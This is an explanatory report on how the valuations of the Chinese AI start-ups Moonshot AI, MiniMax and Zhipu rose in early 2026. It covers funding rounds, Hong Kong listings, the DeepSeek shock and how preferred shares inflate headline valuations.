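# The rise in valuations of Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in early 2026

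## What are Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and what does a valuation measure?

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Moonshot, a private company, raised money at a valuation of $4.3 billion in December 2025 and by March 2026 was seeking more at $18 billion. MiniMax and Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, and by mid-March each had a market value of about $30–40 billion.

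Journalists and investors often group Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu with 01.AI, Baichuan AI and StepFun as China's "AI tigers", start-ups built around language models. They compete with much larger firms. *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (Lin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, plans to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($23.4 billion) on AI procurement in 2026. Two of these larger firms, Alibaba and Tencent, have also invested in all three start-ups.

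### The three companies

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023 with three fellow graduates of Tsinghua University, Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Yang had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Its main product is the chatbot Kimi, released in October 2023. Five months later, Kimi could process two million Chinese characters at once, ten times as many as at its launch, according to The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025).

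Moonshot at first kept its models proprietary. It began releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, after the DeepSeek shock of January 2025. The shock was the market reaction to DeepSeek R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model. Moonshot's K2, released in July 2025, renewed attention to the company after a slow half-year.

The Kimi chatbot is free, and Moonshot charges developers who build its models into their own software. They connect through an API, an interface that lets one program send work to another, and pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about four Latin letters or one Chinese character. A company can give a very large model's parameters away and still sell access because few customers own the hardware to run it. In September 2025, Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens for the latest K2, against $11.25 for OpenAI's standard version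 of ChatGPT, The Wire China reported. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft also joined a $1 billion round in February 2024.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, earns most of its money from consumers. *MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Preview* (Kim, 2025) describes its founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, as a former executive of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Yan sits on the board with his co-founder Yun Yeyi, who is an executive director. The company says it was founded in 2022, but Wikipedia's *MiniMax Group* gives December 2021 and lists different co-founders, Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong.

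MiniMax's best-known products are apps. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, let users talk with invented characters, and Hailuo AI makes video from written prompts. The company also offers an audio tool, an agent for office and coding tasks, and the M series of language models, which began with the open-weight M1 in June 2025. In its listing prospectus, MiniMax reported revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. Talkie and Xingye brought in 35% of that, Hailuo 33%, and the platform that sells API access and other services to businesses 29%. About three-fifths of the Talkie and Xingye revenue came from advertising.

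The headline count of 212 million users is a running total of registered accounts and activated devices since the products began, so one person can be counted several times. An average of 27.6 million users were active each month, and about 1.8 million people paid for something during the nine months. The API had about 2,500 paying customers, defined as those who used at least $50 of service in the period.

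Before the listing, Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax, the games company miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Alibaba is also a supplier. Lin notes that MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than MiniMax's revenue for those months.

Zhipu is the oldest of the three. According to Caixin Global (2026), Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing founded it in Beijing in June 2019, after working together in the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory at Tsinghua University. DIGITIMES also lists Li Juanzi as a co-founder. The university still holds 3.5% of the company, according to WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tang also mentored Moonshot's Yang. Zhipu's legal name, which appears on its stock exchange filings, is Knowledge Atlas Technology,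 and its international brand is Z.ai.

Zhipu's models are called GLM. It unveiled the first large one, GLM-130B, in August 2022, and saved money by training it on used graphics chips bought from game developers. GLM-5 followed in early 2026. Zhipu's customers are mainly institutions. On-premises deployment, which means installing a model on the customer's own machines, accounted for 74% of revenue, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The remaining 26% came from cloud services, chiefly the API. Zhipu also sells a coding subscription, which had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of those results.

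Ant Group, Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan (also called HSG) all invested in Zhipu before it went public, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on a restricted trade list. The company objected and said the effect on its business would not be substantial.

### Private valuations

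A private company's valuation comes from a deal in which a few investors and the company's managers agree on the price of a new share. The company has no daily share price.

Take an invented company with 900 million shares. An investor agrees to pay $10 for each new share, so the existing shares are worth $9 billion at that price. This is the pre-money valuation. The investor then pays $1 billion for 100 million new shares. The company now has 1 billion shares and an extra $1 billion in the bank, and its post-money valuation is $10 billion. The investor owns a tenth of it. In general:

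post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money raised

investor's stake = new money raised ÷ post-money valuation

The $10 billion valuation comes from one buyer paying $1 billion for a tenth of the company, with the other nine-tenths valued at the same price per share. Suppose that three months later a second investor pays another $1 billion for 50 million new shares, at $20 each. The pre-money valuation is now $20 billion and the post-money valuation $21 billion, so the company's stated value has risen by $11 billion on $1 billion of new cash. Each old share has doubled from $10 to $20, but the post-money valuation has slightly more than doubled because it includes the new cash. Several rounds in quick succession can therefore make a company's valuation grow faster than its earlier investors' holdings.

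Reports of funding rounds often omit whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* records the December 2025 round as $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation, and LabIndex's *Moonshot AI* gives $18 billion for March 2026. If the $4.3 billion is post-money, investors valued the company at $3.8 billion before the investment; if it is pre-money, the company was valued at $4.8 billion afterward. The difference is small compared with a fourfold rise, but large enough to distort a comparison between two rounds close together.

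Private investors also tend to buy shares with stronger rights than the founders' shares. MiniMax's last private round, in August 2025, raised about $390 million at a post-money valuation of about $4.24 billion. Its private investors had liquidation preferences, which put them ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company were sold or wound up, and redemption rights, which let them ask for their money back in certain circumstances. Those rights were due to end when the company listed. A post-money valuation counts every share at the price paid for these protected shares, so it probably overstates what the ordinary shares would have fetched.

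### Market capitalisation and the shares that trade

Once a company lists, anyone with a brokerage account can help set its price. Its market capitalisation is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it changes whenever the share price does. Alpha Spread's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd Investor Relations* recorded Zhipu's share price at HK$575 and its market capitalisation at HK$256.4 billion in March 2026. Hong Kong keeps its currency in a narrow band around HK$7.8 to the US dollar. Dollar figures for Hong Kong shares below use that rate, which puts Zhipu at about $33 billion.

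A stock market price is usually better evidence of a company's value than a price set in a private funding round. In a private round, the company can go to the most eager investor, and investors who think the price is too high stay away. In a stock market, shareholders who think the price is too high can sell, which pushes it down. But this works only if enough shares are available to trade. Zhipu has about 446 million shares, so a HK$1 rise in the share price adds about HK$446 million to its market capitalisation, even if only a few thousand shares traded at the new price.

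A company's free float is the part of its shares that people can buy and sell now, which can be much smaller than the total. According to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*, Zhipu offered 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, for about HK$4.35 billion. That price implied a market capitalisation of more than HK$51.1 billion, so the new shares were about 8.5% of the company.

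Most of that 8.5% went to cornerstone investors. In a Hong Kong listing, a cornerstone investor is promised shares and in return agrees not to sell them for a set period, usually six months, called a lock-up. Founders and earlier backers commonly face lock-ups too. Zhipu's cornerstone investors, including Taikang Life Insurance and GF Fund Management, committed about HK$3 billion. Buyers who were free to sell on the first day were left with roughly HK$1.35 billion of the new shares, or between 2% and 3% of the whole company. When a lock-up ends, the free float can grow suddenly without any change in the business.

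### Revenue, ARR and multiples

Companies like these do not yet make profits, so investors usually judge whether their price is high by comparing it with sales. But "sales" can mean either reported revenue or annual recurring revenue (ARR). Reported revenue is what a company earned over a past period under accounting rules, and an auditor checks the full-year figure. ARR is current income from subscriptions and usage, projected over twelve months. A company that earned $10 million from these sources last month has an ARR of $120 million, even if it earned almost nothing the month before.

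ARR and annual revenue can differ widely for a fast-growing business. Zhipu's audited API revenue for 2025 was 190.4 million yuan. In March 2026 its API business had an ARR of 1.7 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global, which is nearly nine times as much. Both figures can be right. An ARR of 1.7 billion yuan means the API business was earning about 142 million yuan a month, or three-quarters of its revenue for all of 2025. ARR shows this growth long before the annual accounts do. But it is calculated as if the latest month were typical, and customers who pay by the token can leave or use less at any time.

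The price-to-sales multiple is the company's value divided by a year's revenue, and it depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. At $33 billion, Zhipu was worth about 310 times its reported 2025 revenue of 724.3 million yuan, or $106 million. Dividing by the API business's ARR instead gives a multiple of about 130, but that leaves out the on-premises work that made up most of Zhipu's 2025 sales. Forecast revenue for 2026 would give a different multiple. A multiple means little unless the revenue figure is stated, and two multiples are comparable only when both use the same kind of revenue. Moonshot's multiple is the hardest of the three to calculate because the company had published no financial results when The Wire China profiled it in September 2025. Any estimate has to rely on whatever sales figures the company or its investors disclose.

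## How did the DeepSeek shock change investors' view of Chinese AI startups?

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company spun off from a hedge fund owned by Liang Wenfeng. Its low-priced V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024. It released the stronger V3 in December 2024, followed in January 2025 by R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built R1. Its researchers trained V3 on mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, rewarding correct final answers, and at first gave it no worked examples of human reasoning. During this training, an experimental version's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That version's writing was hard to follow and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers added further training stages to produce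 R1, which DeepSeek then released as an open-weight model.

On Monday, January 27, 2025, investors around the world sold technology shares because they worried that a cheap Chinese model would threaten the companies then leading in AI. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost just under 17% of its market capitalisation, or $592.7 billion, a one-day record, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

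That worry centred on cost. DeepSeek said it had developed its model in two months for less than $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1, as McKenna (2025) noted in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched or beat o1 on several measures. If a good model could cost so little, AI companies might need far fewer chips and data centres than investors had priced in. Shares in power companies that had soared in 2024 on hopes for AI also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% and Vistra down more than a quarter by mid-afternoon. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the fall a chance to buy, arguing that no major US company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek.

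None of the six AI tigers had listed by the time of the DeepSeek shock, so they had no share prices from which to judge investors' reaction. The evidence of its effect on them comes from what investors said, what the companies did next and how much later funding rounds raised.

### A source of confidence and a competitor

DeepSeek made it easier for Chinese AI startups to attract investors. A senior Alibaba executive told the newsletter AI Proem (2025), in *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides*, that the mood in China's internet industry had shifted dramatically after years of pessimism. Wu Chenglin, founder of the startup DeepWisdom, told the news agency AFP that DeepSeek had given people in Chinese AI a confidence they had lacked. DeepWisdom, which had nearly folded three times, raised 220 million yuan in the year after the shock, according to The Star's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after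 DeepSeek shock*. Despite this confidence, DeepSeek had only 4% of the global chatbot market by web traffic a year after the shock, against 68% for ChatGPT.

DeepSeek also competed with the tigers by giving away a better product. A business that had been paying a startup for access to its model could now download R1 and pay only for the computers to run it, which left startups with weaker, proprietary models little to charge for. Consumers could use DeepSeek's free app instead. Moonshot's Kimi fell from third among Chinese AI apps by monthly users in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025, according to InnovationAus' *China’s Moonshot AI releases new open-source model*.

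Some investors wrote the tigers off. Wu Shichun, the founding partner of Plum Ventures, had expected them to clear the way for the big technology companies. In a speech at Tsinghua in early 2025, Wu said that even the big companies now looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China*. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor and the founder of 01.AI, predicted that only the three companies in that title would survive, and repeated the prediction to Bloomberg in *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). TechNode (2025) reported that Lee also thought investors were moving away from foundation models, the costly general-purpose models on which other products run, and towards applications and infrastructure.

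Lee stood to gain if his forecast came true. Three days before the Bloomberg interview, his company, 01.AI, had launched a platform for installing DeepSeek's models at other companies, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The forecast has not held up so far. In *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (May 2026), Gu, Guan and colleagues counted five leading startups still in the field: DeepSeek and four of the six tigers.

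### The 2025 shake-out

The two that dropped out were 01.AI and Baichuan. 01.AI's retreat began before R1. In mid-December 2024, the company told the teams that trained its largest models and ran their computing infrastructure that they would be reassigned, and Alibaba hired many of them. Lee explained the decision in an interview on January 7, 2025, which appears in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, and that 01.AI would build smaller ones for particular industries. DeepSeek may later have confirmed his judgment. 01.AI also planned to split off several businesses, including gaming and finance, so that each could raise its own money.

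Baichuan's plans changed more abruptly. In early January 2025 it had about 400 employees and aimed to double that number that year, according to Caixin Global (2025). By early March it had laid off its financial services team and was concentrating on medicine, The Korea Times reported in *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025). One co-founder had left in December 2024, and in July 2025 news broke that another was leaving. AI Proem thought this might be the start of Baichuan's exit from serious language model development.

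Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun kept building large models and began giving more of them away. MiniMax released its first open-weight language model, MiniMax-Text-01, in January, shortly after DeepSeek's V3. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that if he could start again, MiniMax would be open from the first day. StepFun released open video and speech models in February. Zhipu released an image generator in March, the same week it announced 1 billion yuan ($140 million) of new funding.

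The half-year was still unsettled. By early July, about 41% of staff at the six tigers had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a Chinese recruitment site, according to KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring*. MiniMax released M1 in June and Moonshot released K2 in July. StepFun's Step-3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed within three days of each other in late July. Zhipu had been counting on GLM-4.5 to lead in coding, but it learned K2's technical details only on the day Moonshot released it, and rushed the last month of training to catch up.

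Giving models away helped these companies win back attention because developers, who are usually a model's first users, could try them at once. Investors could also check a startup's claims, since anyone with enough hardware could run K2 or GLM-4.5 and compare it with R1. A startup's standing therefore depended less on its own account of its technology. But giving models away did not fund the next round of training. Caixin Global (2025) reported in December that Zhipu had lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of the year on revenue of 191 million yuan.

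### Moonshot's recovery

Moonshot had begun 2025 badly. It had been working on K2 since late 2024 and planned to unveil it in mid-2025. When DeepSeek got ahead of it, Moonshot rushed out a stopgap model, K1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, but it impressed few people. K2 did much better. KrASIA noted that by July 28 it was the sixth most used model in the world on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

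In November Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2 that can use tools such as a web browser 200 to 300 times in a row without human help. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored 44.9% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 41.7%, but Moonshot ran the GPT-5 test itself, on the text-only questions. GPT-5 did better without tools, scoring 26.5% to K2 Thinking's 22.3% in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*. On the firm's index of multi-step tasks done with tools, K2 Thinking scored 67 points, one behind two versions of GPT-5 and ahead of every other model tested.

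The low price drew as much attention as the scores. *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (The Star, 2025) includes a calculation that K2 Thinking's API cost between a sixth and a tenth as much as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The actual saving was smaller because K2 Thinking produced far more text per answer. Artificial Analysis spent $356 running its main set of tests on K2 Thinking and $913 on GPT-5. The same tests cost $41 on a recent DeepSeek model, so Moonshot was still far from the cheapest Chinese supplier.

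CNBC reported that K2 Thinking had cost only $4.6 million to train, about $1 million less than DeepSeek's figure for V3. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the figure was not official and the cost was hard to calculate because so much of it went on research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Still, the model settled some doubts about whether Moonshot could keep up with DeepSeek. One investor told CNBC that it proved the company still belonged in the top group (zhangxinyue, 2025).

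### What investors paid in 2025

The clearest evidence of higher valuations comes from much smaller companies. Shi Yaqiong, vice-president of the Beijing fund Jinqiu Capital, told AFP that the kind of project initially valued at $10–20 million in 2024 was expected to start at $20–40 million in 2025. This is one investor's impression, but Shi's team had closed deals with more than 50 AI firms in twelve months.

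Even if the doubling for new firms holds across the market, it is weak evidence about the tigers. Many new AI firms build applications on other companies' models, so DeepSeek was a supplier to them. Shen Qiajin, founder of the startup ideaFlow, told AFP that China had plenty of good app developers but had long lacked a good, cost-efficient model for them to use. The tigers, in contrast, sold models, and DeepSeek had just made models cheaper.

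Startups do not have to announce their funding rounds, so any count for 2025 is a minimum. Zhipu raised at least one round, of 1 billion yuan, which was announced in March. After releasing Step-3, StepFun raised a large round led by Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment. In December, Moonshot closed the round that valued it at $4.3 billion. MiniMax agreed one new round, in August, and received the last payments for two rounds agreed in 2024. Some of this money came from local governments, which may want more than a financial return. Hangzhou, for example, contributed to Zhipu's round, and Zhipu had set up a subsidiary there.

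MiniMax sold shares shortly before the shock and again seven months after it, so its price can be compared before and after. The price per share was $10.46 in March 2024, $12.28 in December 2024 and $15.14 in August 2025. It rose 17% between the first two rounds and 23% between the last two, over periods of about eight and a half months each. The second increase was still far smaller than those that came later. Over the second period, the post-money valuation rose by more than the share price, from $3.12 billion to $4.24 billion, but part of that increase was the new cash. DeepSeek may have raised MiniMax's price by making Chinese models credible and limited the increase by competing with MiniMax, but these figures don't show the size of each effect.

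Moonshot's valuation was even slower to change. Press reports still put it at $3.3 billion in November 2025, ten months after R1's release and just after K2 Thinking's. That figure may have been out of date, and investors might have paid more if Moonshot had asked. This would not explain MiniMax's valuation, because its investors set a new price in August, well after R1's release.

The steep rises began around the turn of the year, with Moonshot's December round and the two Hong Kong listings in January 2026. The DeepSeek shock can explain why investors came to believe that a Chinese startup could build a leading model, but not why they waited about a year to bid up these companies' valuations.

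Hong Kong's stock market had also reopened to new companies in 2025, which gave investors in private startups a realistic way to sell their shares. Gu and colleagues report that this encouraged yuan-denominated funds to start raising and investing money again. The exchange received 208 listing applications in the first half of the year, according to AI Proem, and Zhipu had confirmed in April that it planned to list. Gu and colleagues also found that investors had become less interested in the next version of a chatbot and more interested in coding tools, and that coding ability and revenue were now among the main measures of a model company's value.

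## How did Moonshot go from $4.3 billion to $18 billion in three months?

Moonshot's valuation rose as it sold small stakes at rising prices while the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax climbed in Hong Kong. The $18 billion figure, from March 2026, was an asking price, and investors agreed to roughly that price in May.

Until then, Moonshot's valuation had risen slowly. Alibaba led a $1 billion investment at a $2.5 billion valuation in February 2024, and Moonshot raised another $300 million that summer at about $3.3 billion, according to Sacra.

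### The rounds from December to May

On December 31, 2025, Yang Zhilin told staff in an internal letter that Moonshot had completed its Series C, the third main round of venture funding. The round raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. The venture firm IDG Capital led it with $150 million, and Alibaba and Tencent added to their stakes, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*. TechNode also lists Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, among the investors.

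According to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026), Yang wrote that investors had wanted far more shares than Moonshot was selling, and that the company held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash. Moonshot was therefore in no rush to list. It had raised $500 million without having to publish its accounts, only slightly less than MiniMax and Zhipu were each about to raise by listing. Yang planned to spend the money on AI chips, the next model, K3, and rewards for staff.

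Less than three weeks later, two people with knowledge of a new deal told CNBC that Moonshot was about to close a round at a $4.8 billion valuation. CNBC's *Alibaba-backed startup Moonshot AI valuation up $500 million* (2026) did not give the size of the round, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from new cash. If Moonshot was raising $500 million and both valuations were post-money, the new cash would account for the whole increase and the share price would not have changed.

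By mid-February the target valuation had doubled. Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation* reported that Moonshot had begun talks in late January about taking extra money to satisfy demand, and was aiming for a valuation of $10 billion. Existing shareholders Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had committed more than $700 million to the first part of the round. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that Moonshot might miss its target. The same day, however, CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* cited a Chinese report that the $700 million raise was close to completion at a valuation of more than $10 billion, and that Moonshot had already started another round at $10–12 billion.

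*Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*, published by Bloomberg on March 14, reported that Moonshot had secured the $700 million at a $10 billion valuation and had opened talks to raise up to $1 billion more at about $18 billion. Bloomberg could not establish who was taking part.

Yang had been in no hurry to list Moonshot, but on March 26, Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had spoken to the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about going public in Hong Kong. The talks were at an early stage, no date had been set and a listing was not certain. Moonshot was still trying to complete the private round.

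HF Capital, an adviser to some of the investors, said in early May that Moonshot had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* reported that Meituan's venture arm, Long-Z, led the round with more than $200 million. Jiemian's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* lists the other investors as Tsing Ventures, the state-owned phone company China Mobile, and CPE, a private equity firm. But the deal was still on the verge of closing on June 8, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026).

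| Reported | Sum | Valuation | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Closed |
| January 19, 2026 | Not given | $4.8 billion | Close to closing |
| February 17 | More than $700 million | $10 billion | Committed; valuation still a target in one report |
| March 14 | Up to $1 billion | About $18 billion | Sought |
| May 6–7 | About $2 billion | More than $20 billion | Agreed; not yet closed on June 8 |

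### Did anyone pay $18 billion?

None of these reports describes a completed deal with a headline valuation of $18 billion. Moonshot was still seeking the money in late March, and the next reported deal came in May. But the May terms imply almost the same price. Bloomberg Law reports that Moonshot was valued at $20 billion after the investment, so subtracting the $2 billion of new money gives a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. The investors received about a tenth of the company.

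Bloomberg did not say whether the $18 billion valuation Moonshot sought in March was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, the May investors accepted the asking price and invested twice as much as Moonshot had first sought. If it was post-money and included $1 billion of new cash, Moonshot had valued its existing shares at $17 billion, and the May investors paid about 6% more. Either way, investors agreed to pay at least the March price within two months, and the March talks probably grew into the May round.

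Investors who bought in December gained somewhat less than the rise in Moonshot's valuation, because the company kept issuing new shares. If the $4.3 billion and $10 billion valuations were both post-money, and Moonshot sold $700 million of shares between them, the share price rose to about 2.2 times its December level by February and 3.9 times by May. The valuation rose to 4.2 times its December level, from $4.3 billion to $18 billion. Any further share sales between February and May would widen this gap.

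Moonshot probably did sell more shares, although the reported totals for early 2026 conflict. In February, CnTechPost reported that the two latest rounds had raised more than $1.2 billion, with $500 million from December and $700 million from the new round. In May, it cited the Chinese outlet LatePost for a total of $1.9 billion from three rounds that closed in January and February. The figures are consistent if LatePost's three rounds include the Series C, which Yang announced on the last day of December. The third round would then have raised another $700 million beyond the $1.2 billion, perhaps at the $10–12 billion valuation.

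Two other totals support this reading. CnTechPost reports that Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion in the six months to May. The $2 billion May round and the $1.9 billion add up to that figure, leaving no room for a separate $500 million in December. Jiemian reports that Moonshot has raised more than 37.6 billion yuan, or about $5.5 billion, since its founding. Subtracting the $2 billion from May and the $1.3 billion from 2024 leaves about $2.2 billion. That is enough for the $1.9 billion and some early funding in 2023, but not for a separate Series C as well. Both totals are rounded minimums, so this estimate is uncertain, but Moonshot seems to have raised about $1.4 billion in the first two months of 2026, twice the amount in Bloomberg's reports.

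### Zhipu and MiniMax as a yardstick

Investors pricing a private company usually start from the market capitalisation of a similar listed company, adjust for differences in sales, growth and technology, and apply a discount because private shares are hard to sell. Before January 2026 Moonshot had no close listed match. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private, and Alibaba and Tencent earned most of their money from other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax were among the first large language model developers anywhere to list, and their shares gave Moonshot's investors market prices to compare it with every trading day.

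Investors quickly revised their view of Moonshot after seeing how those shares were doing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi's valuation jumped by $500 million in a month* (2026). The table compares Moonshot's valuation with the average market capitalisation of its two rivals, using figures from CNBC for January, CnTechPost for February and May, and Bloomberg for March.

| 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot | Moonshot as a share of rivals' average |
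|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | $13 billion | $15.2 billion | $4.8 billion | 34% |
| February 17 | $29 billion | $34 billion | $10 billion | 32% |
| Mid-March | $30–40 billion | $30–40 billion | $18 billion (sought) | 45–60% |
| May 6 | $53 billion | $32 billion | $20 billion | 47% |

Between January and February, the rivals' average valuation slightly more than doubled, and so did Moonshot's. Moonshot stayed at about a third of their average, so the rise in Hong Kong is enough to explain its increase. That rise cannot explain the 80% increase in Moonshot's asking price from mid-February to mid-March, when the rivals' value rose much less. Investors were now accepting a smaller discount, and two of the reasons for that discount had weakened. Bloomberg had noted that Moonshot trailed both rivals in turning its technology into revenue, but its sales jumped after it launched Kimi Claw,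 an AI agent service, in February. The difficulty of selling private shares also mattered less because Moonshot might go public.

Over the whole period, Moonshot's valuation rose less than Zhipu's. Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion in December, about two-thirds of the roughly $6.6 billion implied by Zhipu's offer price in January. By mid-March, Zhipu's market capitalisation had risen fivefold, to about $33 billion, while Moonshot's valuation had risen a little over fourfold, to $18 billion.

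The comparison also suggested that investors could profit from a listing. An investor who bought at $18 billion would nearly double the investment if Moonshot listed at $35 billion, less the effect of any new shares. CNBC's sources expected Moonshot's price to keep rising in later rounds because so many investors wanted to own the next Chinese AI company to list. Investors were paying partly for the chance of a listing, which Yang had played down in December.

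Investors who valued Moonshot this way relied on the Hong Kong prices being sound. If Zhipu's small free float had pushed its price too high, their valuation of Moonshot was too high as well, and they could not easily get out of the deal.

### Why existing backers kept buying

Alibaba and Tencent had bought Moonshot shares at much lower prices, and the price rose with each new round. One reason to keep buying was to avoid dilution, the shrinking of an owner's stake when a company issues new shares. Alibaba reported a stake of about 36% in its annual report for the 2024 financial year, as cited in *Deep Research* (2025). An owner with 36% who did not invest in the February round, which sold about 7% of the company, would have ended with 33.5%. Keeping 36% would have cost about $250 million.

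Alibaba also sells the computing power that Moonshot needs. It contributed about $800 million to the February 2024 round, just under half of it as credits for its cloud service, according to Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. A credit probably costs Alibaba less than its face value, yet it counts in full towards the sum raised. Reports of the 2026 rounds mention no credits, but Moonshot could still spend some of the cash on Alibaba's cloud service.

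A higher price also increases the stated value of the shares a backer already owns. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) notes that venture and mutual funds in the United States commonly revalue all their shares in a company at the price of its latest round. Valued this way, a 36% stake in Moonshot was worth about $1.5 billion in December. After the February round, it would have been worth about $3.3 billion, even if its owner had bought no new shares and been diluted.

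A price set mainly by existing shareholders, as in February, is therefore weaker evidence than one that newcomers are willing to pay. But existing shareholders often know more about a company's sales than outsiders do, and Alibaba and Tencent put in more money. The May round is somewhat better evidence because, although its leader, Meituan, was already a backer, China Mobile and CPE do not appear in the accounts of the earlier rounds.

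### Preferred shares and the headline price

Venture investors' protected shares, known as preferred shares, usually give them a choice if another company buys the business. They can use their liquidation preference to take their money back first, or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the sale price. In the simplest case, with one group of preferred shareholders:

investors' payout = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X

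Here I is the sum invested, P is the post-money valuation and X is the company's sale price. Suppose the May investors had this protection and a buyer later paid only $5 billion for Moonshot. Their tenth of the company would be worth $500 million as ordinary shares, but they could claim their full $2 billion. The owners of the other nine-tenths would share the remaining $3 billion. The post-money valuation does not reflect this difference in value between preferred and ordinary shares.

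Gornall and Strebulaev measured the effect on the valuations of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read each company's legal filings to learn what every class of share would receive in a sale, a listing or a liquidation. They modelled the company's value as moving randomly until one of those events, with a volatility of 90% a year. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price, and calculated the company value at which those investors' expected payout, discounted to the present, equalled what they had paid. From this they valued the other shares.

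In the published 2020 version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value. The price of the newest shares overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The gap can be large, as it was at the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev put its fair value at $2.2 billion. A year later Square listed at $9 a share. It had guaranteed the 2014 investors at least $18.56 worth of shares for each one they held, so it gave them an extra $93 million in shares, at the expense of other shareholders.

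The size of the overstatement depends on the contract. For a $100 million investment with standard protections at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, the model gives a fair value of $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. The overstatement rises to 36% if the newest investors get paid before all earlier ones. If they are instead guaranteed their money back in a listing, it is 56%, and if they can instead claim twice their money in a sale, it is 94%. Unissued staff options also add to the overstatement, because the post-money valuation counts them as existing shares. The standard example sets aside 5% of the company for these options; at 10%, the overstatement is 37%. CnTechPost reported in May that Moonshot planned to increase its option awards significantly to keep its researchers.

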